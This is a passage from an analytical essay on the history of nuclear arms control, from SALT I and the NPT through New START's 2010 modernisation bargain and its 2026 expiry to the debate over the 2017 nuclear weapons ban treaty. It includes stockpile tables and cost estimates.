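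Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued for a ban on MIRVs in 1969. He warned that if negotiators left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and that they might fool themselves into thinking they had accomplished something. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. According to the Kirkus review of her book *The Game of Disarmament*, Myrdal called SALT I "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race", and the growth in warheads supports that description.

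SALT I did not necessarily cause the build-up. The United States first tested MIRVs in 1968, before the talks began, and without an agreement the Soviet Union might have built both MIRVs and more silos. But the ABM Treaty should have made MIRVs less attractive, because one of their purposes was to overwhelm missile defences. Both governments still built MIRVs after agreeing to do almost without such defences.

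### Arms control as competition

Nixon and Kissinger knew about this gap. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where he thought the United States had a significant advantage. A few weeks before the summit, Nixon told Kissinger that he couldn't care less about SALT, and he had earlier promised his military chiefs that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves".

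Some historians think these remarks show what arms control was for. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John Maurer listed advantage over a rival among the motives for limiting weapons. He argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that Nixon's officials used SALT to slow the Soviet build-up in missile numbers while protecting American leads in technology. Brendan Green similarly argues in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that American leaders doubted mutual deterrence would stay stable and used agreements to steer the arms race toward areas where they expected to win.

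Kieninger accepts that Nixon and Kissinger wanted an advantage but thinks their policy was self-defeating, because they misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have MIRVs. Kissinger had promised that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the agreement, and it did. But Soviet missiles were bigger and could carry more warheads, so Americans soon worried about the safety of their own missile silos. In some intelligence projections, the Soviet Union would have 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, about twice as many as it built.

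Myrdal saw the superpowers as colluding at the expense of everyone else. If Maurer and Green are right, she misread two rivals who each accepted the limits they expected to hurt the other more. SALT I would then also be a poor test of what Thomas Schelling and his colleagues had recommended. Under Schelling's theory, MIRVs in silos were the kind of weapon to avoid, but the officials who wanted to ban them lost the argument to the White House and the Pentagon. Myrdal's supporters can reply that arms control should be judged by the treaties governments sign rather than by what theorists recommended. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* describes how the Reagan administration kept the vocabulary of strategic stability but used it to argue for American superiority.

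### Bargaining chips and payments

Kissinger also provided the standard example of a bargaining chip that nobody traded. In 1973 he backed the long-range cruise missile partly to have something to give up in the next round of talks, but later found that the Pentagon wanted to keep it. The United States did trade away most of its planned missile defences in 1972 and all its intermediate-range missiles in 1987. Such trades are difficult because a chip has value only if the other side believes its owner might keep it. To build one, a government needs the support of people at home who want the weapon, and those people then resist the trade.

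The evidence that governments win military support for treaties by funding new weapons is stronger, at least for SALT I. In June 1972 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told Congress that his support for the agreement depended on money for new strategic weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Critics see similar bargains behind the 1963 test ban and New START. However, the Pentagon was working on both Trident and the B-1 before the Moscow summit, so SALT I may have given it a new argument for weapons it already wanted. The Pentagon also could not be sure of getting those weapons. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, though Reagan later revived it.

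SALT I also created pressure to build weapons by publishing unequal numbers. Marshall Wright, an official who handled relations with Congress, predicted in May 1972 that the public would ask why the Soviet Union could have more launchers. The administration could answer that the Soviets had a building programme and the United States didn't. Wright thought this would persuade only "the most sophisticated 5%" of Americans and that everyone else would ask why the United States had no programme. The complaint that SALT I had given away American superiority helped turn opinion against SALT II.

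### Five permitted owners

In 1966, before anyone had signed the NPT, Myrdal compared it to an eleventh commandment against carrying nuclear weapons and asked, "why should it only be valid for some?" Sweden could have built a bomb, so it had something to bargain with. The Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order* explains that her delegation wanted to combine the NPT with a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to the production of bomb material. Those two measures would have restrained the superpowers too. Myrdal called it "a riddle" that the superpowers gave priority to a pledge that bound only other countries.

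Alva Myrdal was asking for arms control, and in her Nobel lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence* (1982), she also endorsed a freeze as a realistic first step. She objected to partial measures only when they required their sponsors to give up nothing.

Craig and Ruzicka think the NPT's supporters gave up their best chance to correct this in 1995, when the treaty was due to expire unless its members renewed it. The Cold War was over, and the states without nuclear weapons could have renewed the treaty for a limited time or refused to renew it until the nuclear powers began to disarm. Instead, they extended it indefinitely without a vote. Craig and Ruzicka think money was part of the reason for the campaign for extension, because think tanks and university programmes on nonproliferation would have lost their purpose and funding without the treaty. They give little direct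 evidence for this motive, and many of the campaign's supporters sincerely believed that more states would build bombs if the treaty lapsed.

The threat also seems unlikely to have worked. A state that leaves the NPT frightens its neighbours more than it frightens Washington, and most members benefit from the treaty because it restrains those neighbours. Joseph Nye, a Harvard scholar and former official, had defended the inequality on these grounds in 1986. He argued that it could be morally acceptable under certain conditions, including that the nuclear powers relied less on their weapons over time. As with the American bishops' conditions for accepting deterrence, nobody was responsible for deciding whether the nuclear powers had met Nye's conditions.

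The five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons still have them, which fits the charge that the treaty legitimizes their arsenals. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons without the treaty's permission, and they show no more sign of disarming than the five. If the treaty's approval kept arsenals in place, the unapproved ones should be easier to remove.

In 2000, Schell argued more boldly that nuclear arsenals inspire other countries to build their own, which he called "proliferance", and that the world could therefore choose only between abolition and the unrestricted spread of nuclear weapons. He counted eight nuclear powers. Kaldor (2026) counted nine in a June 2026 speech, *The relevance of Alva Myrdal to our current conundrum*. One new nuclear state in 26 years is too many, but it is not unrestricted spread, and the policy Schell considered incoherent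 held up much better than he expected. It may not continue to do so. Kaldor also noted talk in Finland, Poland, Japan and South Korea of acquiring nuclear weapons.

### Did the experts rule out abolition?

Schell attributed the survival of the arsenals mostly to ideas. Early in the Cold War, American officials said disarmament was impossible because the Soviet Union was hostile and too secretive to inspect. Over time they came to say it was impossible for any states, because someone could always cheat. In 1983 a group of Harvard authors asked why the world should not abolish nuclear weapons and answered, "Because we cannot."

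For Schell, the Soviet collapse tested whether the Soviet Union had been the obstacle to disarmament. If it had been, its disappearance should have reopened the question. Instead, American officials planned to keep thousands of warheads indefinitely. In January 2000 Russia, which was short of money, proposed a limit of 1,500 strategic warheads each, but Washington insisted on at least 2,000 to 2,500. Schell thought policymakers had come to see deterrence, which they once considered a necessary evil, as a positive good.

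Gallagher supports part of this account, although she favours arms control. She argues that experts trained to ask how force levels affect stability take political relations as given, and so have little to say about how to change them. In her view this has made strategic stability "more of a hindrance than a help". Craig and Ruzicka add that only people who stay within the accepted discourse get funding and access to officials.

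Yet Craig and Ruzicka accept the argument that Schell blamed for the impasse, and expect the fear of cheating to stop disarmament before the last few nuclear powers give up their weapons. They argue that only a world government could overcome this fear, and they criticise campaigns that promise to eliminate nuclear weapons without one. If they are right, the obstacle to abolition is real, though the experts may have discouraged people from looking for ways around it.

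### The Association's reply to Schell

The Arms Control Association answered Schell within weeks in an editorial, *The Folly of Disparaging Arms Control* (2000), which called his critique "bizarrely distorted" and accused him of ignoring a decade of achievements. It credited START I with cutting deployed strategic warheads by almost 50% and predicted that START III could bring the total cut to about 80%. It also listed as an achievement the permanent extension of the NPT, which Craig and Ruzicka later counted as the great missed opportunity.

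The editorial was unfair to Schell in places. It complained that he wanted "immediate abolition" and had no practical proposals. Schell wanted a commitment to abolition at once, but he expected that destroying the last warhead would take a long time. He also wanted governments to set out the stages of reduction below the numbers already under negotiation and to decide when the smaller nuclear powers would join. But he wanted a president to win an election on the issue first, and the Association was right that few American voters were interested.

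The Association's main argument was that each successful step "will build confidence" that a country can be safe with fewer nuclear weapons. But Gallagher notes that SALT I, the ABM Treaty and SALT II produced a backlash rather than momentum toward larger cuts, because some Americans thought Moscow was lulling the West while pulling ahead. The first treaty to abolish a class of missile came fifteen years after SALT I.

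The Association's better argument is that negotiators learned how to count and check each other's weapons. In 1972 the superpowers promised not to interfere with the satellites they used to monitor each other, and set up a commission to handle complaints. In SALT II they agreed to count any missile of a type tested with several warheads as carrying several. The INF Treaty added inspectors on the ground. START I combined all of these and limited warheads as well as launchers. Mikhail Gorbachev's willingness to accept inspectors made the biggest difference, but American and Soviet officials already had most of the definitions they needed.

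*Sustainable disarmament* was one attempt to answer Schell while keeping arms control treaties. *U.S. Arms Control Policy in a Time Warp* (2001) proposed that Washington continue negotiating verifiable treaties but organise them around eliminating nuclear weapons instead of deterrence. Schell could have agreed to that, despite the title of his essay.

The treaties the Association was counting on mostly failed. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia then abandoned START II, and the two governments never negotiated START III. The 1996 test ban treaty is still not in force. But the Association's forecast for warheads still came true. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads was about 85% below what each superpower had declared in 1990, although New START and START I counted bombers differently.

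### What the stockpiles show

The table gives rounded totals for the years of the main treaties. They include warheads in storage and short-range weapons, most of which no treaty limited.

| Year | Event | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | NPT opens for signature | 29,500 | 9,500 | 39,500 |
| 1972 | SALT I | 26,500 | 14,500 | 41,500 |
| 1979 | SALT II | 24,000 | 28,000 | 53,000 |
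| 1986 | World peak | 23,500 | 40,000 | 64,500 |
| 1991 | START I signed | 19,000 | 28,500 | 49,000 |
| 2001 | START I cuts completed | 10,500 | 9,000 | 20,500 |
| 2026 | New START expires | about 3,700 | about 4,300 | under 10,000 |

The American figures up to 2001 come from the government's declassified count. The rest are outside estimates, and the Soviet ones could be wrong by thousands. Some estimates put the 1986 world total at 70,000. The 2026 figures leave out retired warheads waiting for dismantlement. Including them brings the total to Kaldor's "some 12,000".

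During the first 18 years in the table, when the superpowers signed the NPT, SALT I and SALT II, the world stockpile grew by more than 60%. Nearly all of the increase was Soviet. The American stockpile had peaked in 1967 and was shrinking, mainly because the armed services were retiring old short-range and air-defence weapons. So the treaties of this period did not stop the Soviet build-up, and they do not explain the American decline.

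The world total then fell by about two-thirds between 1986 and 2001. START I accounts for only part of this. Under its counting rules, the two sides declared about 20,800 deployed strategic warheads in 1990 and about 11,500 in December 2001, a cut of 9,300. Their combined stockpiles fell by about 28,000 between 1991 and 2001, so START I accounts for about a third of that fall even if it is credited with the entire cut in deployed warheads. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed from missiles and bombers.

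The timing also suggests that other causes mattered more. In September 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and from ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps a week later, also without waiting for a treaty. By 1994 the American stockpile had fallen from 19,000 weapons to 11,000, and START I did not come into force until December of that year. Over the next seven years, while both governments carried out the treaty, the American total fell by less than 500.

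President George W. Bush's administration made the next large American cut, halving the stockpile between 2002 and 2008. Gallagher notes that the administration considered formal arms control unnecessary and sometimes dangerous. It did sign a short treaty with Russia limiting deployed strategic warheads, but the treaty had no inspection rules of its own and did not cover warheads in storage.

The end of the Cold War would probably have led the United States and Russia to make most of their reductions without any treaty. Britain and France, which were not parties to START, offer a rough comparison. Each cut its arsenal by nearly half between 1991 and 2020. The United States and Russia cut theirs by 80% or more, but they had started with far more weapons than they had uses for.

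START I still did things that unilateral cuts could not. When the Soviet Union broke up, it left strategic weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia. Russia refused to bring the treaty into force until the other three had joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons, and Ukraine did so last, in December 1994. The treaty also let each side inspect the other's missiles and watch it destroy launchers. Neither side could inspect the short-range weapons covered by the 1991 announcements or watch them being destroyed, and Washington has never been able to establish how many of them Russia destroyed.

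The reductions were not deep enough to force either country to give up deterrence, or even to rely on a small force. Myrdal said in her Nobel lecture that an adviser to President Kennedy had thought 100 to 200 long-range missiles would be enough to deter an attack, and that later experts usually settled on about 400. In her view, any more than that only added to the danger. More than forty years after the missile talks began, New START still let each side deploy 700 missiles and bombers.

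## What did the elite turn toward abolition after 2007 achieve?

By 2006 most of the treaties the Arms Control Association had counted on had lapsed or stalled, and hardly anyone with influence in Washington was talking about abolition. On 4 January 2007, four men who had helped run American nuclear policy called for abolition in the *Wall Street Journal*. George Shultz had said "Let's do it" at Reykjavik. Henry Kissinger had later warned against unconditionally removing even the intermediate-range missiles from Europe. The other two were Democrats: William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Sam Nunn, who had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world*, the abolitionist David Krieger (2007) was amazed less by the article's proposals than by who had signed it.

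### Why former managers of deterrence endorsed zero

*A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) called nuclear weapons essential to security during the Cold War, but argued that relying on them for deterrence was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". North Korea had just tested a bomb and Iran was enriching uranium. New nuclear states would lack the safeguards against accidents that Washington and Moscow had built up over decades, and nobody could count on deterring terrorists who got hold of a weapon.

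These are reasons to stop the weapons from spreading and to secure the material, which a government can do while keeping its own arsenal. The four connected them to abolition through the need for other countries' cooperation. States without nuclear weapons increasingly doubted that the nuclear powers would keep their side of the NPT. The four wrote that unless Washington committed to eliminating nuclear weapons, other countries would not see the practical steps as "fair or urgent".

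The article listed eight steps. Governments would give leaders more warning time before a launch, cut nuclear forces in every country that had them, eliminate short-range weapons meant for forward deployment, and work to ratify the test ban. They would also secure all bomb material, control uranium enrichment, stop making material for weapons, and try harder to settle the regional conflicts that lead countries to want a bomb. Arms controllers had proposed most of this before, and none of it would require a state to give up its last warhead. In remarks published by the Arms Control Association, one speaker called the article "hugely important" for reviving the subject, but said it gave little detail about how to take the steps. Thomas Schelling complained in 2009 that abolitionists had not explained why a world without the weapons would be safer.

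In a second article, in January 2008, the four named many former officials who supported them. These included Frank Carlucci, who had relayed the Joint Chiefs' estimate that eliminating ballistic missiles would cost $390 billion, and Melvin Laird, who had made his support for SALT I conditional on funding for new weapons. The article also reported that in August 2007 an American aircraft had mistakenly carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, and that for 36 hours nobody knew the warheads were missing.

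Their emphasis then changed. The booklet *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons* reprints the first four articles, and the third, "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent" (January 2010), called for urgent investment in the weapons laboratories, whose budgets had fallen. It argued that a country with fewer warheads needs more confidence in each of them, and pointed out that inspectors in a disarmed world would need the laboratories' scientific skills. In 2011 the four wrote that America must keep a reliable stockpile as long as nuclear weapons exist, but also argued that relying on it encouraged, or at least excused, the spread of such weapons elsewhere.

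*Next Steps in Reducing Nuclear Risks* went further in March 2013, setting three conditions for American cuts below the limits then in force: strict reciprocity, verification, and "adequate and stable funding" for the arsenal. The 2007 article had not mentioned funding for the arsenal. The four still wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons eventually.

### Two ways of promising zero

The four had set no date. Global Zero, an international campaign launched in December 2008, did. Its commission included Richard Burt, who had negotiated START I, the former senator Chuck Hagel and an adviser to Russia's president, according to Kyodo News (2009). The plan they published in June 2009 had four phases:

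- 2010–13: the United States and Russia agree to cut to 1,000 warheads each, counting those in storage.
- 2014–18: they agree to go down to 500 each by 2021, while the other nuclear powers freeze their arsenals and then cut in proportion.
- 2019–23: every state capable of building a bomb ratifies an agreement to reach zero.
- 2024–30: they halve the remaining arsenals by 2025 and dismantle the rest by 2030.

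The campaign defended this pace by noting that the United States and Russia had destroyed more than 40,000 warheads in the previous twenty years, twice as many as the plan required. But those were mostly weapons the two countries no longer needed, and the last 500 would be much harder to give up. The plan included unannounced inspections and an "agreed mechanism" for enforcement, but did not specify who would act against a country that cheated. It also set no limits on missile defences, which George Lewis calculated would become a problem somewhere below 500 warheads.

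The two countries never negotiated the first cut. Global Zero now aims for abolition by 2045. Hagel, whose commission had wanted to eliminate the arsenal, became defence secretary in 2013 and oversaw its modernisation.

*A Joint Enterprise* (Andreasen, 2009) records that Barack Obama endorsed the four statesmen's initiative after his election. In a speech on 5 April 2009, published as *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*, he committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, though he thought this might not happen in his lifetime. Until it did, he promised to keep a "safe, secure, and effective arsenal" for America and its allies. Anyone who later accused him of abandoning one promise for the other overlooked that he had made both together.

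Obama set no deadline for abolition, but he made several nearer-term promises. He wanted a new treaty with Russia by the end of 2009 and got one in April 2010. He said he would pursue ratification of the test ban "immediately and aggressively", but never brought it to a vote. He also promised to seek a treaty to end the production of bomb material, but negotiations did not begin. The summits he held to meet another promise, to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, had some success. Nunn reported in 2016 that the number of countries with weapons-usable material had fallen from 32 to 24 in six years (Foreign Policy Blogs, 2016). But nearly 2,000 tonnes remained, and armed forces held 83% of it, in stocks that were not the summits' main focus.

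### What New START cost

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It restored the inspections that had ended with START I in December 2009. It did not limit warheads in storage or short-range weapons, and it "explicitly permits modernization", according to *Senate Executive Report 111-6*.

The American constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty. If all 100 voted, Obama would need 67, and his party and its allies had 58. Forty Republican senators and one independent had told him in December 2009 that they would oppose further cuts unless he also modernised the arsenal. Congress had by then ordered him to submit a ten-year modernisation plan with any new treaty.

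He submitted the plan in May 2010. It set aside $80 billion for warheads and the laboratories and factories that maintain them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it also included "well over $100 billion" for submarines, missiles and bombers. Senator Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican, questioned whether this was enough. In November the administration raised the $80 billion to over $85 billion, with $4.1 billion of the increase due by 2016.

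Kingston Reif, an analyst at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the treaty, described the increase as a response to Kyl. The Obama administration's *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010) attributed it to new requirements and better cost estimates. Both explanations are probably true. The designs for two new plants had advanced from about 10% to 45% complete, and their estimated costs had risen. About a quarter of the $4.1 billion seems to have been for contractors' pensions. But officials chose to announce the money while they were looking for Republican votes.

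Senator Lamar Alexander, a Republican, wanted the promise in writing. The Congressional Record (2010) prints the letter he and three colleagues sent Obama on 16 December, and Obama's reply four days later that he would pursue the programme "for as long as I am President". Alexander told the Senate that a country reducing its warheads should make sure it wasn't left with "a collection of wet matches". The record also contains an article in which Shultz, Kissinger and three other Republican former secretaries of state gave the modernisation money as a reason to ratify. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour and Kyl against. It also required Obama to certify that he intended to modernise or replace all three kinds of delivery system.

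| | Planned by May 2010 | Added during the Senate debate | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads, laboratories and factories | $80 billion over ten years | About $5 billion | Spending below the plan at first, well above it by 2020 |
| New uranium and plutonium plants | Build both | $340 million by 2016, as part of the $5 billion | The uranium plant is years late, and the government dropped the plutonium plant |
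| Submarines, missiles and bombers | Well over $100 billion | A formal commitment to modernise or replace all three | Work continues on all three |

The narrowest estimate of the treaty's price is therefore $5 billion over ten years. This is probably too low, because the earlier plans were also drawn up with the Senate in mind. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FY2011 Nuclear Weapons Budget Fact Sheet* described the February 2010 budget request as an attempt to build support in Congress for Obama's nuclear agenda.

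A broader estimate starts from the $6.4 billion that the weapons complex received in 2010. With 2% inflation, keeping its purchasing power constant would have cost about $71 billion over the next ten years. The November plan came to about $86 billion, so the real increase was around $15 billion. Some of that would have been needed anyway, because the complex had lost a fifth of its purchasing power in the previous five years.

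Replacing the delivery systems would have cost much more, but less of that cost can be attributed to the treaty. The Navy's missile submarines were due to start retiring in 2027, and the Navy had begun developing their replacement in the 2010 budget year. Any president who wanted to keep a deterrent at sea would have had to pay for new submarines. The Senate's condition made it harder for Obama to give up one kind of delivery system, such as the land-based missiles, but he had not proposed doing so.

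### Critics on the left and the right

Some disarmament campaigners thought the bargain showed that abolitionist language helped secure money for weapons. Greg Mello, who ran a disarmament group in New Mexico, wrote of an "Obama disarmament paradox" in February 2010, when the first increase appeared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Plan Shows Cuts and Massive Investments* noted that officials claimed a much smaller stockpile "would not lead to a smaller, less costly infrastructure". If so, cutting warheads would save little of this money.

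The best evidence for Mello's view is how Democrats in Congress behaved. In 2007 and 2008 they refused George W. Bush money for a new type of warhead. Dianne Feinstein, one of that warhead's leading opponents, signed the letter of December 2010 asking Obama for full funding of his modernisation plan. Obama's plan was different because it extended the life of existing warheads and promised no new military capabilities. It was also easier for Democrats to support a president who had said he wanted the weapons gone. Laird had made a similar demand in 1972, but in 2010 some of the people asking for the money also wanted abolition.

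The administration replied that cuts and modernisation depended on each other. Robert Gates, Obama's defence secretary, said that Washington could not reduce its stockpile and keep a credible deterrent unless it either resumed testing or modernised. But the stockpile fell by only about a fifth, from 5,113 warheads in September 2009 to 4,018 seven years later, according to the government's declassified figures, whereas George W. Bush had cut it by half.

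Some Democrats also thought abolition naive. In November 2007, Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, and John Deutch, who ran the CIA under Clinton, replied to the four statesmen in an article, "The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy". They argued that governments build bombs because they expect to be safer with them, and that an American promise to disarm in the distant future would not dissuade them. Obama answered such critics in Prague, saying "I'm not naive" and warning that fatalism about the spread of nuclear weapons amounted to accepting that someone would use them.

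Brown and Deutch's prediction has held up fairly well, since North Korea went on testing and China expanded its arsenal. But the United States still had thousands of warheads, so these years don't show what other countries would do if it had almost none.

Conservatives also doubted that Obama would keep his side of the bargain. Before the vote, one told the Washington Post that the administration was "intellectually committed" to modernisation but wondered whether it would stay committed once it had its treaty. A senator read the remark into the Congressional Record. The administration postponed the plutonium plant in 2012 and later abandoned it. Reif (2013) reported in *Fact Sheet* that both the administration's requests and Congress's appropriations had fallen short of the projections. Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee responded by trying to block money for carrying out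 the treaty. The administration could reply that its November plan had called the figures projections, "not a 'fixed in stone' judgment", and that Congress had itself capped defence spending in 2011.

The complaint was fair at the time, but the shortfall did not last. The plan had projected at most $9.8 billion for the weapons complex in 2020, but Congress provided about $12.5 billion that year and about $19 billion in 2024. Obama's successors and later Congresses approved most of this growth, years after he had secured the votes for New START.

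### The bill and the expiry

In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, a quarter more than its estimate two years earlier. The total includes $357 billion to operate and maintain the forces, $309 billion for new delivery systems and the weapons they carry, and $129 billion for likely overruns, so it is not comparable with Obama's $85 billion. The estimated cost of one new system, the Sentinel land-based missile, had risen by 81% to about $141 billion by July 2024.

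New START had been weakening for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). He later offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same.

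Donald Trump did not accept the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. He called it a "bad deal" and said he wanted a better one that included China. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power made no sense while China was building up and Russia had so many short-range weapons. The concern about China is reasonable, since it had about 200 warheads in 2020 and has more than 600 now, but the United States and Russia have about 4,000 each, according to the same report. Because Washington made Chinese participation a condition, Beijing's refusal also prevented limits on Russia. Moscow answered that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

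After the treaty expired, Axios reported that the two sides had discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said it was hard to imagine an informal extension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). But he said both sides wanted talks soon, and their armed forces agreed to restore high-level contacts. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

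On 28 September Peskov said that talks on replacing New START should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Neither Russia nor the United States has accepted a binding limit in its place. Both can put stored warheads back on their missiles, because the treaty never required them to destroy the ones they removed.

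## Should a ban come before or after disarmament?

By 2017, many states without nuclear weapons had given up waiting for Russia and the United States to disarm, and 122 states voted that year for a treaty banning the weapons. Critics who favor a step-by-step approach think the ban came too early. They want the nuclear powers to first stop testing, stop making bomb material, cut their arsenals and learn to verify each other's cuts, with everyone agreeing on a ban at the end. Supporters of the prohibition-first approach think the states without nuclear weapons should outlaw them now, so that stigma and legal and financial pressure will lead the owners to disarm later.

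### Two orders of events

The step-by-step approach starts from what nuclear-armed states will accept. A ban on possession removes no weapons until those states join it, and they won't join until they think they can do without the weapons. The earlier steps should help them reach that point. A country that can't test will struggle to develop new warheads, and inspectors who have watched rivals dismantle 5,000 warheads will be better prepared to watch them dismantle the last 50. A government that believes in deterrence can also support most of the steps.

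| Step | What it needs | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Ratification by 44 named states | Nine have not ratified, counting Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| End to production of bomb material | Consensus at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva | Negotiations have not begun |
| Deeper cuts | Agreement between Washington and Moscow, and later the other owners | No talks on a successor to New START |
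| Verified dismantling of warheads | Access to secret designs, or a way around it | Researchers have tested methods, but no treaty uses them |
| Prohibition | All of the above | 75 states have gone ahead without it |

The first two steps need the consent of nearly every state that might object, so a single refusal can delay them for decades. The approach also gives the nuclear powers a respectable reason to wait. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of states that includes Japan, asked the 2026 NPT conference to reaffirm a 2010 promise that disarmament should proceed in a way that promotes "undiminished and increased security", according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Each nuclear power decides for itself whether a step would diminish its security.

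Supporters of a ban reject that condition. One delegation told a preparatory meeting for the conference that disarmament "must not be conditional on the geopolitical security environment", according to a United Nations record. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, argued in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) that instability makes elimination more urgent. He may be right about the danger, but a government that feels threatened is also less likely to give up a weapon it relies on.

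The case for a ban before disarmament draws on the treaties that banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both times, sympathetic governments left a forum that worked by consensus and wrote a ban without the largest military powers. Campaigners hoped that stigma would restrain even the powers that stayed out, but the American record on landmines is poor evidence for this. The United States last used landmines on a large scale in 1991 and stopped exporting them in 1992, before the ban existed. In November 2024, it approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

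These precedents look weaker than they did in 2017. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and it has since left the landmine treaty along with Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, because all five fear Russia. They had been members for years, but the stigma didn't stop them from leaving once they thought they needed the weapons. The 1993 ban on chemical weapons led to the destruction of all declared stockpiles, but the United States and Russia had helped negotiate it and had already decided to get rid of theirs.

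### From Oslo to the vote of 2017

The 2010 NPT conference was the last to agree on a final document. In that document, every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". Norway, Mexico, Austria and others built on this statement a diplomatic campaign that became known as the humanitarian initiative. They wanted governments to discuss what a nuclear explosion does to people before discussing deterrence.

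Norway held the first conference in Oslo in March 2013. Delegates from 127 states heard from doctors and relief agencies, and concluded that no state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion. At the second, in Nayarit in February 2014, the Mexican chairman said that governments had usually outlawed weapons before eliminating them. The five nuclear-weapon states boycotted both meetings, but the United States and Britain came to the third, held in Vienna that December and attended by 158 states. Austria ended it with a pledge to "fill the legal gap", because nuclear weapons were the only weapons of mass destruction not banned by treaty. More than 120 states eventually endorsed the pledge.

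A UN working group debated the question in Geneva in 2016. The nuclear-armed states did not attend, so their allies argued for the step-by-step approach, in which a ban would follow once arsenals were very small. Most of the other participants wanted to negotiate a ban in 2017. The chairman had hoped for consensus on a report, but Australia asked for a vote, and the group recommended negotiations by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. The General Assembly approved the negotiations that December by 113 votes to 35.

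The negotiations took about four weeks, over two sessions. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The vote was nearly unanimous because the governments most opposed to the treaty had stayed away.

### What the treaty bans and how an armed state could join

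Members of the TPNW may not develop, test, make, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not host another country's nuclear weapons, or help, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty forbids. If Germany and Belgium joined, the ban on hosting would require them to return the American bombs on their soil. Most lawyers think the ban on encouragement also bars members from relying on an ally's promise to use nuclear weapons on their behalf.

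An armed state could destroy its weapons first and then join the treaty, with inspectors checking afterwards that nothing was left, much as they did in South Africa. If it joined first, it would have to take its weapons off operational status at once and, within 60 days, submit a "legally binding, time-bound plan for the verified and irreversible elimination" of the whole programme (treaty text reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). A "competent international authority" would negotiate the plan with the state, and the other members would have to approve it. In 2022 the members decided that the state would have ten years to finish, with a possible extension of up to five. It would also have to put its remaining nuclear material under international inspection.

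Under these rules, an armed state's duties don't depend on what its rivals do. If Britain joined, it would have to take its missiles off patrol immediately, even if Russia didn't plan to join. The treaty doesn't allow reservations, so Britain couldn't make its membership conditional on Russia's. An armed state that joined alone would therefore be disarming unilaterally. Several armed states could avoid this by agreeing to join on the same day, but they would have to negotiate that agreement themselves, and it would probably closely resemble the bargain at the end of the step-by-step approach.

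### Has the ban put pressure on anyone?

Supporters expected the ban to affect investors, allies of the nuclear powers and public opinion before it affected the arsenals. They don't claim that it would quickly remove any warheads, so the growth of China's arsenal since 2017 does not refute them.

Some investors responded. In January 2018 ABP, a very large Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level. Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign that tracks such investments, found that the number of financial institutions with substantial links to the main producers fell from 338 in 2021 to 306 in 2022, but the money they provided rose from about $685 billion to $746 billion. The campaign may embarrass banks without delaying weapons production, because when one fund sells its shares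 another buys them, and the producers' main customers are governments that will pay whatever the weapons cost.

The law has also put less pressure on investors than campaigners hoped. In 2025 the European Commission proposed that its sustainable investment rules treat weapons as prohibited only if most EU countries had joined a treaty against them. Nuclear weapons would not count as prohibited, because Austria, Ireland and Malta are the only EU countries that have joined the TPNW.

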